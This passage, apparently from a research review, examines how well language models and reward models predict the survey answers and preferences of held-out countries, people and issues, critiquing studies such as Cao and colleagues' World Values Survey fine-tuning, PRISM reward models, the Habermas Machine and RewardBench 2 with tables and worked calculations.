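Language can change along with the country, and a translated question may not mean quite the same thing. Models may also answer differently in different languages. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, separated the effect of language from that of country. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four language models, in seven languages and for 13 combinations of language and country. Changing only the language moved the models' answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1, but three models ended up slightly further from the answers of people who speak that language, and one ended up slightly closer. When the prompt also asked how a person from the country would answer, all four models moved closer, by 0.019 to 0.075.

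The World Values Survey aims for nationally representative samples, while most preference datasets recruit online. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) wanted raters from five countries but could not find enough people in Malaysia or Zimbabwe on Prolific, a widely used recruitment site. People who do sign up in such countries may resemble online workers elsewhere more than they resemble their neighbours, which would make a held-out country's preferences look easier to predict than they are.

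People also argue about different things in different countries. If participants write their own prompts, as in PRISM, the prompts from a held-out country will include its own controversies, so the model is tested on new people and new issues at once. Finally, people in different countries use answer scales differently. If respondents in one country choose "strongly agree" more readily on every subject, their answers will differ from everyone else's even if their priorities are the same.

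A drop in accuracy can come from any of these, and each needs its own control.

| What changes | Control that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Language and translation | Compare countries that share a language, or people in one country who answered in different languages |
| Recruitment | Recruit in the same way everywhere, or reweight each sample to match the country's population |
| Live issues | Put the same questions to everyone, and test new issues separately |
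| Use of the answer scale | Subtract each country's average tendency across unrelated questions, or ask people to rank options |
| Coverage in the language model's original training text | Compare the model's error on each country before and after fine-tuning |

Commercial data sometimes come with several of these controls built in. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GeoReward*, collected clicks on advertising images from ten countries on a single shopping platform, so recruitment varied less than usual. When they asked a general-purpose model which of two pictures of a product people in a given country would prefer, it often chose the same picture whichever country they named. (The researchers work for Alibaba, which runs the platform.)

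### New countries and new questions

Cao and colleagues used the same survey questions for every country and held out two groups of countries. One group contains all eight African countries in their data, so the model trains on nobody from the continent. The other contains 11 countries with medium GDP, such as Peru, Czechia and Malaysia, many of which have close neighbours in the training data. Nigeria and Morocco belong to both groups. The roughly 60 new questions concern political participation and political systems, while the training questions cover subjects such as trust, migration and corruption.

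Their main measure is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions p and r with their midpoint m:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, r) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i r_i \log_2 \frac{r_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + r_i}{2}$$

The resulting similarity is 1 when the distributions match and 0 when they don't overlap. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it ignores the order of the answers. The table gives the similarity between predicted and real answers after fine-tuning.

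| Model | Known countries, new questions | African countries, known questions | African countries, new questions | Medium-GDP countries, known questions | Medium-GDP countries, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 0.766 | 0.859 | 0.767 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 0.781 | 0.869 | 0.781 | 0.882 | 0.781 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.770 | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.877 | 0.781 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 0.777 | 0.881 | 0.783 | 0.890 | 0.784 |
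| Distil-Qwen-7B | 0.756 | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.833 | 0.834 |
| Distil-Qwen-14B | 0.777 | 0.816 | 0.827 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
| Distil-Qwen-32B | 0.800 | 0.821 | 0.815 | 0.830 | 0.846 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that new questions are harder than new countries. The results for the first four models clearly support this. For a held-out country, moving from known to new questions lowers their similarity scores by 0.085 to 0.106. On new questions, moving from known to held-out countries does not lower their scores and raises most of them slightly.

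The three Distil-Qwen models don't fit this pattern. They do about as well on new questions as on known ones, and usually slightly better. They do worse on new questions when measured by Wasserstein distance, but their performance drops at least as much on new countries. The conclusion therefore holds for two of the three model families.

There is no test of known questions in known countries, because each combination of country and question has only one distribution of answers, and training used it. We therefore don't know how much worse the models do on a known question when the country is new. The table does show the effect of leaving out a whole continent instead of scattered countries. On known questions, every model does worse on the African group than on the medium-GDP group, by 0.009 to 0.052. Even the African group includes some countries similar to ones in training, since Egypt,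 Libya, Morocco and Tunisia share a language and a majority religion with Jordan and Iraq.

Fine-tuning raised the average similarity of the Llama instruct model from 0.613 to 0.823, and with a random wrong country in the prompt it still reached 0.786. So 82% of the improvement did not require the right country. Across the seven models, the share ranges from 47% to 90%. (The text of the study puts the average loss from naming the wrong country at 16.7%, but the scores in its results table imply about 3%.)

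The country's name matters somewhat, even for countries absent from fine-tuning. On known questions about African countries, the Llama instruct model scored 0.881 with the right name and 0.826 with a wrong one. Shuffling the answer options lowered the score slightly more, to 0.820. Apparently, part of what the model learned about familiar questions was where the popular answers appear in the list.

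Two further checks are more encouraging. Fine-tuning on the Chinese version of the survey gave almost the same results as the English version (0.816 against 0.823 for the Llama model). The models fine-tuned on the World Values Survey also improved on Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, which has different questions. Llama's similarity on the Pew survey rose from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten countries it had trained on, and from 0.613 to 0.755 for the medium-GDP countries. It correctly named the most popular answer in 56% to 57% of cases.

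Cao and colleagues also compared the models' predictions across countries. With or without fine-tuning, the predictions differed less from country to country than people's actual answers did.

### How making countries alike improves the average

Training a model to minimize its error can lead it to understate the differences between countries. Suppose the share of people who answer yes in a country typically differs from the world average by 10 points, and the model's estimate of that difference is typically off by 10 points in either direction. If the model predicts each estimated difference in full, its mean squared error is 100. If it halves every estimate, it misses half of the real difference, which contributes 25 to the error, but it also halves its estimation mistake, which contributes another 25. The total error falls to 50. The variance between countries in its predictions also falls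 to 50, while the true variance is 100. The less accurate a model's estimates for individual countries are, the more it can reduce its error by predicting similar answers for all of them.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, propose a measure that detects this. For each question q, they average the countries' answer distributions to get a centroid, p̄. They then measure how far each country c is from the centroid and average over all countries and questions:

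$$\mathrm{CD} = \frac{1}{|Q|\,|C|}\sum_{q}\sum_{c} \mathrm{JSD}(p_{c,q}, \bar{p}_q), \qquad \mathrm{CDP} = \frac{\mathrm{CD}_{\text{model}}}{\mathrm{CD}_{\text{human}}}$$

A value of 100% means the predictions for different countries are as far apart as the real answers. Lower values mean the predictions understate the differences between countries, and higher values mean they exaggerate them.

To see whether ordinary scores would reveal the problem, the researchers took real answers to six World Values Survey questions from six countries and moved each country's answers 20% of the way toward the six-country average. The measure fell to 62%, but the change introduced an error of only 0.5% of the median error of the language models they tested. Even giving all six countries identical answers produced an error of only 0.022, compared with a median of 0.235 for the models. A system that captured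 no differences between countries could therefore have about a tenth of a typical model's error, provided it predicted the average answer correctly.

That figure casts doubt on one of the baselines in the study by Cao and colleagues. For known questions, they predicted a new country's answers by averaging those of the training countries, and report a similarity of only 0.509 to 0.518. On the six questions above, the average answer has a similarity of 0.978, or at least 0.85 if calculated with the square root of the divergence, which some software reports. The studies use different countries and questions, and the average here includes the countries it is compared with, but these differences hardly seem large enough to explain the gap. If the average of other countries would score 0.85 or more, the fine-tuned models may have improved little on it.

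Chae and colleagues also compared three ways of prompting a model to imitate survey respondents, using four models and two questionnaires. Detailed personal profiles gave the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence from real answers in six of the eight combinations of model and questionnaire, but preserved only 14% to 59% of the differences between countries. Prompts that gave only the respondent's country exaggerated those differences to between 184% and 501% of their real size. Much of the loss with detailed profiles may have occurred because the researchers drew the profiles' traits from the same list for every country.

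The measure captures only the size of the differences, so it could stay at 100% even if the predictions for India and Germany were swapped. Checking whether the model puts countries in the right order on each question would catch such swaps. The measure also doesn't show whether the preserved differences come from culture, translation, response style or the make-up of the samples, though reweighting the human samples to match national populations changed the human figure by less than 1%.

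### Where the variety is lost

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, traced a related loss through the stages of training. The study covers 12 countries and 21 World Values Survey questions, 15 for training and six for testing. All 12 countries were in the training data, so only the questions were new. The models predicted each respondent's answer from a profile of about 60 words. The main measure is the standard deviation of the predicted answers within a country divided by the standard deviation of the real answers, so a value of 1 means that the predictions vary as much as the real answers.

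| Version of the 70-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | Spread kept, five Western countries | Spread kept, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before post-training | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Tülu 3 after preference training (DPO) | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| The DPO version, fine-tuned on the survey | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

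The biggest loss of spread in the model's answers came with instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. This step had little effect on accuracy, but it opened a gap between Western and other countries. Fine-tuning on the survey raised accuracy by eight points and widened the gap. For Nigeria, the final model kept 11% of the real spread. Raising the randomness of the model's answers did not help.

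A model that gives one answer per profile can be accurate and still show less spread than people's real answers, because people with the same profile disagree. Ziaei estimates that a model predicting the correct average answer for every profile would keep about 31% of the spread. By that standard, the predictions for the Western countries vary more than the profiles justify, and those for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya vary less.

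On one question, the fine-tuned model's answers did not vary within or between countries. Asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the model answered "never", the lowest point on the ten-point scale, for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries where the survey included the question. The real averages were 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria. The model was still right 79% of the time, because most people everywhere gave the lowest answer.

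PLURAL directly measured the loss of differences between countries. Agarwal and colleagues turned survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 synthetic preference pairs, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a language model for each of five countries. Each model trained on data from the country it was meant to represent, so the study did not test a held-out country. It tested the models on a way of measuring values that was left out of training, using 900 written dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of middle managers that scores societies on nine dimensions, such as how much they accept inequalities of power.

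The models' average distance from their countries' GLOBE scores fell by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India). This is good evidence of transfer from one questionnaire to another, and from multiple-choice answers to written advice. But the five adapted models kept only about 18% of the variation between the real countries' scores, so much of the improvement may have come from a shift that all five shared. Testing each model against every country's scores would show how much.

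The training data didn't cause the loss of variation. Using only a person's synthetic preference pairs, a simple classifier could identify which of the five countries they came from 78% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same data, the models kept 30% of the variation.

In 66% of blind comparisons, raters from India, Japan and Brazil judged the adapted model's response more typical of their country's values than the original model's, although the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant. The researchers had selected the dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary dilemmas.

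### Pairs on which a country disagrees

Reward models have a similar problem, because a model that ignores countries already predicts most people's choices. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained separate reward models for seven countries in PRISM: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. It held out 15% of the participants in each country, so it tested on new people from countries already in the training data. All the conversations were in English, including those from Chile, Mexico and Israel.

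Their method starts from a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data. It can filter out training pairs on which the global model already agrees with the participant. It can also weight the rest, so that a pair counts for less the more strongly the global model prefers the response the participant rejected. The weight is

$$W = \min\left(e^{(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})/\beta},\ 1\right),$$

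where the two rewards come from the global model and β controls how sharply the weight falls. With β at 1, a pair on which the global model scores the rejected response 2 points higher gets a weight of 0.14. The idea is to learn subtle differences while limiting the influence of extreme or careless judgements.

With Tülu 3 as the global model, average accuracy was 62.55% before any training on a country's data. Ordinary fine-tuning on each country raised it to 62.86%, and the best version of the method, which used only the weighting, raised it to 63.01%. The percentages for each country imply a total of about 2,265 test pairs, so the 0.46-point gain over the global model amounts to roughly ten pairs. That difference is too small to show whether the models learned anything about the seven countries.

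A second test uses only the pairs where a participant's choice contradicts the global model, so the global model scores zero. On the other pairs, a model can be right by copying the global model, so success there is no evidence that it has learned about the country. Oh and colleagues report this test for all seven countries, using a smaller global model from the OpenAssistant project. The last column gives the approximate accuracy on the remaining pairs, which can be calculated from the other two columns.

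| Training | All pairs | Pairs that contradict the global model | Remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1% | 27.4% | 87% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 92% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 35% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% | 78% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% | 88% |

The models in the last two rows differ by less than a point overall but by 12 points on the contradicting pairs. One has changed much more from the global model, becoming more accurate on the pairs the global model got wrong and less accurate on those it got right. A developer who saw only the overall scores would think the two models were nearly the same.

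The model trained only on filtered data scored 63% on the contradicting pairs and 35% on the rest, so it had mostly learned to disagree with the global model. Oh and colleagues therefore treat a high score on the contradicting pairs as a warning sign when the overall score is low.

The subset also doesn't isolate national preferences. It includes pairs where the participant chose carelessly and pairs where the global model made a mistake that people anywhere would correct. Without collecting new data, the model trained on Chileans could be tested on the pairs where Australians contradict the global model. If it did equally well on those, it would have learned to fix general mistakes.

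Oh and colleagues also tested the models on survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, where the average similarity between the models' answers and a country's real answers rose from 83.0% to 89.7%. But they included only four countries, chosen partly because the method had already done well there, and Australia's score fell slightly.

### Profiles borrowed from another country

Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) found in *Prompts to Proxies* that simulated people from a country were not the best guide to that country, which suggests that predictions for it do not depend mainly on local knowledge. Their system has a language model invent up to 300 varied personal profiles and answer a survey as each of them. A regression then selects a small set of profiles and weights them so that their combined answers match a real population's on some of the questions. The researchers then test whether the same weighted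 set predicts the population's answers to the remaining questions.

Wang and colleagues compared how well profiles written for Hong Kong and profiles written for the United States predicted Hong Kong's answers. The American profiles did better on average. They attribute this to the wider range of answers from the American profiles, which gave the regression more variation to use.

However, the regression fitted the weights for the American profiles to Hong Kong's own answers, so this did not test a held-out place. The result shows that a varied set of simulated people can be reweighted to resemble another population, but not that a model can predict a population without any local answers. The labels "American" and "Hong Kong" also describe what the researchers asked for, and the same language model wrote and played both sets of profiles.

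On questions where the two populations' answers differed most, both sets of profiles did worse, but the Hong Kong profiles beat the American ones more often. An average over all questions gives little weight to those where local profiles help, because the two populations answer most questions similarly (the correlation is 0.85).

On the political questions that Cao and colleagues held out, the same system reached a similarity of 0.71 to 0.75 for the United States, Great Britain and Hong Kong, using fewer than 200 answer distributions from each place. The model fine-tuned on about 8,400 distributions from 46 countries reached 0.78. This rough comparison suggests that asking people in a new country a modest number of questions may replace much of the data from elsewhere.

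## Testing on issues left out of training

A model may have plenty of data on a person but none on the subject it has to predict, as with Ana's view on assisted dying in the grid of people and issues. This can be a hard test. In the study by Cao and colleagues, new questions lowered most models' scores more than new countries did. But a "new" question can be anything from a rewording of one in the training data to a question on a subject unlike anything in training.

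### How new an issue can be

Suppose the training data include people's views on requiring a permit to buy a gun. A test question can then be new to any of four degrees.

| Step | Test item | What could carry over from gun permits |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | Should the law require a licence to buy a firearm? | The answer itself |
| New question on a known topic | Should owners have to lock their guns in a safe? | An attitude to gun laws |
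| New topic | Should abortion be legal? | Party, ideology or a broad value |
| New kind of task | Which of two replies to a question about chest pain is better? | Perhaps a liking for caution |

The same model could pass one step and fail the next. If it has learned that people who support gun permits like legal restrictions, it will correctly predict that most of them want guns locked away. It will also predict that they want to restrict abortion, which is wrong for most of them in the United States, so it would do worse than chance there. A model that has learned which party people support would get both questions right, but knowing someone's party would not help much in predicting how they want medical advice phrased.

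Many published tests stop at the second step, often because similar questions appear in both the training and test sets. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) had a language model generate debate questions from 152 handwritten examples, and they kept 2,922 of the generated questions. One cluster of 25 questions concerns food taxes and includes both "Should there be a tax on junk food?" and "Should we remove all tax on food and groceries?" They set some whole clusters aside and divided the remaining questions into 2,320 for training and 300 for testing. If they did not set the food-tax cluster aside, a test question from it would have about 21 questions from the same cluster in the training data.

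Relatives like these can hide a failure to generalize to new issues. Suppose 60% of the test questions have a close relative in training, and a model answers 80% of those correctly and 55% of the others. Its overall score is 70%, although it does barely better than a coin toss on the new questions.

Holding out whole clusters of questions keeps the test questions from resembling the training questions only if the clusters are far enough apart. Bakker and colleagues grouped their questions by meaning into more than 100 clusters, then chose the split that gave the training and test sets a similar spread of topics. With clusters that narrow, food taxes could count as a new topic while taxes on the rich remain in training. A paper that reports results on "unseen topics" should therefore include how similar the test questions were to their nearest training questions.

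### Whether people's opinions hang together

Ana's known views help predict her view on a new topic only if her views are connected. Political scientists have argued about how connected ordinary people's views are since *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) concluded that most people's political opinions are only loosely connected. Converse called the connection "constraint" and defined it much as a machine-learning researcher would, as how well one could predict a person's other opinions from one already known.

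Converse compared American voters with candidates for Congress. Between pairs of domestic issues, the average association was 0.23 among voters and 0.53 among candidates, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Between a domestic issue and a foreign one, it was 0.11 among voters and 0.25 among candidates. If two yes-or-no questions each divide people evenly, guessing a person's answer to one from their answer to the other is right 53% of the time at an association of 0.11, 56% at 0.23, and 64% at 0.53.

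Voters' answers also changed between interviews. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. One reply to Converse is that if single answers are unreliable, they will correlate weakly even when the opinions behind them are closely connected. For example, if two opinions correlate at 0.5 but only half of the variation in each answer reflects the opinion, the answers correlate at 0.25. Averaging several answers on each topic would reveal the stronger connection. Other researchers found that opinions had become more connected in later surveys, although critics attributed the increase to changes in the questions. Others argue that many more citizens draw on core values than Converse thought.

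Coppock and Green (2022) question the idea that politically active people have connected opinions because they reason from principles. If so, changing their minds on one issue should also change their minds on related ones. Coppock and Green found no sign of this in a sample of such people. Their experiment suggests another explanation, that others are more likely to reproach political elites for taking inconsistent positions.

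A model could accurately predict a party activist's views on abortion from the activist's views on guns because the party enforces its positions on both. In that case, a good score on the new topic would be no evidence of a value that explains both opinions.

A bad score is also ambiguous, because a person's views on two issues may be unrelated. Suppose Bilal's view on guns comes from growing up on a farm and his view on abortion comes from his church. No value links the two, so knowing his view on guns doesn't help predict his view on abortion, and the best estimate is the share of the population that supports legal abortion. A model that fails to transfer between these issues is right about Bilal, while one that confidently infers his view on abortion from his view on guns treats him as more ideological than he is.

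The ceiling on a new issue therefore depends on how closely people's opinions on different issues are connected and how consistently people answer. Researchers can estimate it when the same people have answered both the old and new questions. They could fit an ordinary statistical model on some respondents to predict the new answers from the old, then test it on the rest. A preference model that has never seen the new questions is unlikely to beat that score. If it comes close, it has learned most of the connection between the old and new answers.

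### Known people and groups, new questions

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on individuals in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* They turned answers from the World Values Survey into statements, gave language models a sample of one person's statements, and asked which other statements the same person would agree with. The leading models at the time were right in 55% to 65% of cases, and a demographic description could not replace the person's own statements. The survey asks several questions about most of its topics, so a held-out statement could share its topic with statements the model had read, which puts much of the test at the second step described above.

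*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) predicts a person's new judgements from a written summary of the values their past judgements seem to express. One language model writes the summary, and another makes the predictions from the summary alone. The summaries kept more than 70% of the useful information in the past judgements and predicted new ones better than demographics did, though the past judgements themselves predicted best.

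A profile that describes a person's values should help most on topics unlike any the person has already judged. The 70% figure doesn't show whether it does, because a profile that says someone "dislikes crude jokes" may just restate their past ratings of crude jokes. Researchers could write the profile from judgements on some topics and test it only on others. If predictions from the profile lost less accuracy on the new topics than predictions from the raw judgements, the profile would have captured something more general than the answers it came from.

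In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) tested whether connections between answers help a model predict new ones. They gave Llama-3.1-70B example questions with a group's answers, then had it predict the group's most common answers to other questions. The groups were countries in GlobalOpinionQA and Democrats, Republicans and Independents in OpinionQA.

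In one version, the examples used the group's real majority answers. In another, the language model chose the answers without human data, by searching for a set in which each answer was easy to predict from the others. A third version randomly changed answers in the second version's set so that the same number were correct, but they were no longer easy to predict from one another.

With the real answers as examples, the model was 71.2% accurate on GlobalOpinionQA and 81.0% accurate on OpinionQA. It did just as well with its own coherent answers (71.7% and 81.9%), even though fewer of them were correct. With the incoherent answers, its accuracy was about eight points lower on both surveys, and on GlobalOpinionQA it was no better than with no examples.

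So the model does more than look up the most similar example, since that would work equally well with either set of equally accurate answers. It apparently infers a general outlook from the examples and applies it to the new question. But the outlook may be a stereotype the model had already learned from ordinary text, and the examples may mainly prompt the model to use it. Mahbub and colleagues say the method assumes that a group's position on one issue constrains its position on related ones, which is what Converse called constraint. As Converse's work would suggest, the examples improved predictions significantly for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, whose opinions don't match any party's set of positions.

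The test is also easier than predicting individuals' answers on new topics, because the researchers used majority answers and split the questions without regard to topic.

### What the Habermas Machine's tests held out

Some of the largest experiments with held-out topics come from work on group agreement. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built at Google DeepMind, writes statements that people with different views can endorse. It works in four steps:

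1. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph giving their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements from these paragraphs.
3. A reward model reads one member's paragraph at a time and predicts how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule and shows the group the winner.

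The members can then criticize the winning statement, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms. Bakker and colleagues had built a similar system two years earlier, but it picks the statement with the highest average predicted agreement and has no round of criticism.

All the tests used new participants, and they differed in how new the questions were.

| Test | People | Questions |
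|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues, known topics | New | 300 new questions from clusters used in training |
| Bakker and colleagues, new topics | New | 302 questions from 14 held-out clusters |
| Tessler and colleagues, main experiments | New | Included topics from 12 held-out clusters, out of 105 |
| Tessler and colleagues, citizens' assembly | 200 new, representative of the UK | Nine questions on topics that training participants had rated important |

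The assembly tested generalization to new people but not to new topics, because its questions concerned subjects such as immigration, Brexit and climate change, which the training data had covered.

Bakker and colleagues describe their system's results on known and new topics as similar, but some loss on new topics is quite possible. Participants rated the system's statements above the average opinion written by other members of their group 78% of the time on known topics and 76% on new ones. They rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time on known topics and 59.5% on new ones. Given the published margins of error, this second drop of 5.5 points is right at the edge of statistical significance.

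In the later study, Tessler and colleagues recruited three groups of participants, partly to check that the results held on the new topics. Across the three groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time.

These percentages describe finished statements, so they don't show how often the reward model correctly predicted a person's ranking. A good writing model could produce popular statements even with a poor reward model. Bakker and colleagues measured the reward model's contribution by removing it and showing participants a single unselected draft. Selection by the reward model raised the odds of agreement by about 13%, while fine-tuning the writing model had raised them by about 49% over a prompted model. In the Habermas Machine, the reward model apparently contributed more than the writing model. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*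 (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) credits the predicted vote with most of the system's success, and reports that the reward model, with only 1.4 billion parameters, did better than a much larger general-purpose model without fine-tuning.

Bakker and colleagues also checked whether the statements reflected the particular group or would have pleased anybody. When generating a statement, they left out some members' opinions without telling those members. On a seven-point scale, the excluded members agreed with the result about half a point less than the included ones, but rated its quality about the same. This is good evidence that the system uses people's opinions, but it comes from the groups of five, which discussed only the known topics.

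Even a perfect result on new topics wouldn't show whether anything had carried over from one issue to another, because the reward model always receives the person's own opinion on the issue at hand. If Dora has just written that assisted dying should be legal with strict safeguards, the model only has to recognize which statements agree with what she wrote, not infer her view from her other values. That skill is useful, but there is no obvious reason it should depend on the topic. Predicting her reaction without her written opinion would be a much harder test.

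In Bakker and colleagues' experiments, participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers excluded participants whose two sets of ratings disagreed too much, about 31% of people in the evaluations. This removed careless participants, but probably also some people with the least settled opinions. The results therefore apply best to people with steady views.

### From one preference dataset to another

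Ordinary reward models don't receive a written opinion, so they rely on what they learned in training. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others from which the models had seen no examples. Three of their datasets concern helpfulness: HelpSteer3, the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and UltraFeedback. The table gives pairwise accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B trained on each dataset's original labels.

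| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | **79.3%** | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | **72.6%** | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | **77.3%** |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 79.3% on HelpSteer3 and 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, a drop of 18.3 points. Part of the drop arises because Anthropic Helpful is a harder test. Even the model trained on it reaches only 72.6%. The fair comparison is down each column, between the model trained on the test dataset and models trained on other datasets. By that measure, about 6.7 points of the drop reflect the difficulty of the test and 11.6 reflect the change of dataset.

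The need for this correction is obvious in the harmlessness datasets, where some models do better away from home.

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | **72.5%** | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | **89.3%** | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | **91.1%** |

The models trained on the other two datasets score three and seven points higher on PKU-SafeRLHF than the model trained on it. Someone who read only the first row would conclude that the Anthropic model improves by 20 points on unfamiliar data.

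Le and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model, Qwen3-8B. Across both models, training on another dataset lowers scores by an average of 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 points for harmlessness. So the models carry over most of what they learn about harmlessness between these datasets, but less of what they learn about helpfulness.

It isn't clear that any of the loss comes from new issues, because the datasets also differ in labelling and style. People judged the responses in HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful, whereas GPT-4 judged those in UltraFeedback. The average preferred response has 389 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues say they can't separate these causes. A cleaner test would train on some topics within a single dataset and test on others, which would keep the labelling and most of the style the same.

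Success is also hard to interpret, because response length could explain some of it. The preferred response is usually the longer one in all three helpfulness datasets (56% to 59% of pairs) and the shorter one in all three harmlessness datasets (it is longer in only 34% to 43%). A preference for short replies learned from one harmlessness dataset would therefore carry over to another. Le and colleagues never tested a helpfulness model on harmlessness or the reverse, where relying on length would usually favor the wrong response.

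They were mainly interested in weak-to-strong training, a way of studying how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model, the teacher, learns from the original labels and then labels new pairs for a larger model, the student. The table shows the results for Llama models trained this way on HelpSteer3.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
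| Teacher, 1 billion parameters | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, ordinary training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, rewarded for confident predictions | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Student, with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Same large model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

Testing only on the training dataset, HelpSteer3, would give a misleading comparison of the second and third rows. Rewarding the student for confident predictions, so that it copies fewer of the teacher's mistakes, lowers its score by 3.8 points on HelpSteer3 but raises it by 6.6 on Anthropic Helpful and 2.8 on UltraFeedback.

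Anchoring, the researchers' own method, penalizes the student when its internal representation of a response moves far from the original language model's. The theory is that training on one dataset overwrites general knowledge with habits specific to that dataset. Anchoring improved accuracy on all three datasets in this example, but it doesn't always work. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with anchoring scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its teacher's 59.4%.

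Across all combinations, students with anchoring scored 5.45 points below a large model trained on the test dataset's own labels. Large models trained on another dataset's original labels scored 5.22 points below that same baseline. The teacher's errors therefore explain very little of the remaining gap, and better labels of the same kind would hardly reduce it. To close it, a developer would need data from more kinds of conversation, or a method that generalizes better from one kind.

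### Prompts that models had not seen before

Reward models can also score well on a benchmark because they, or the language models they are built on, were trained on its prompts. *RewardBench 2* was designed partly to prevent this. About 70% of its prompts are unreleased questions people had asked chatbots, and Malik and colleagues checked the collection for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

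The 20-point drop may reflect more than the new prompts, because most categories of the new benchmark also set each good response against three bad ones instead of one. If a model wins 90% of single comparisons and its mistakes are independent, it wins all three in 0.9³ of cases, or 73%, which is a drop of 17 points. Mistakes probably aren't independent, since a model that scores the good response too low will tend to lose several comparisons at once, so the format's effect should be smaller. *RewardBench 2* also added difficult categories, such as following precise instructions, on which its highest-scoring model reached only 66.3%.

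Researchers could isolate the effect of new prompts by using the same two-response format and the same categories for old and new prompts. Malik and colleagues did find a more direct sign that familiarity with a benchmark affects scores. Scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for Malik and colleagues' own, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the original benchmark.

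A new prompt doesn't always raise a new issue. Most of the benchmark's categories concern whether an answer is correct, safe or on topic, and the responses were chosen so that one is clearly better than the others. A high score is therefore evidence that a reward model recognizes good answers to unfamiliar questions, but little evidence that it can predict which side a person will take on an unfamiliar controversy.

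Malik and colleagues also used reward models to train a chatbot. The chatbot performed markedly worse when its training prompts came from a different collection than the reward model's, even if the reward model had scored well on the benchmark. Using different underlying language models for the chatbot and the reward model reduced performance even more.

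## Testing on new people and new issues at the same time

When a chatbot's reward model is in use, most of its predictions concern people who supplied no training data, and many also concern issues that the training data don't cover. In the grid of people and issues, Dora's view on assisted dying is in the corner where both are new. Researchers more often hold out only people or only issues, but good scores on those two tests don't show that the model would cope with both changes at once.

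### Why two good scores don't guarantee a third

Suppose a model of yes-or-no survey answers has learned only how often each known person says yes and how popular each known proposal is. Ana is known but assisted dying is a new issue, so the model predicts her answer from how often she says yes. Dora is new but the tax proposal is known, so the model predicts her answer from the proposal's popularity. It might be right 70% of the time in both tests. For Dora on assisted dying, it has neither piece of information, so it guesses and is right 50% of the time.

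The losses on new people and on new issues don't determine the loss when both are new. Suppose a model scores 80% when it knows both the person and the issue, and 75% when only one is new. If knowing the person and knowing the issue each add five points independently, the score with both new is 70%. If either kind of knowledge can substitute for the other, as in the survey example, the score may be much lower. If the 80% came from memorizing what particular people think about particular issues, that advantage is lost once either is new, so the score stays at 75% when both are. The results of Cao and colleagues look most like this last case, since most of their models did no worse on new questions when the country was also new.

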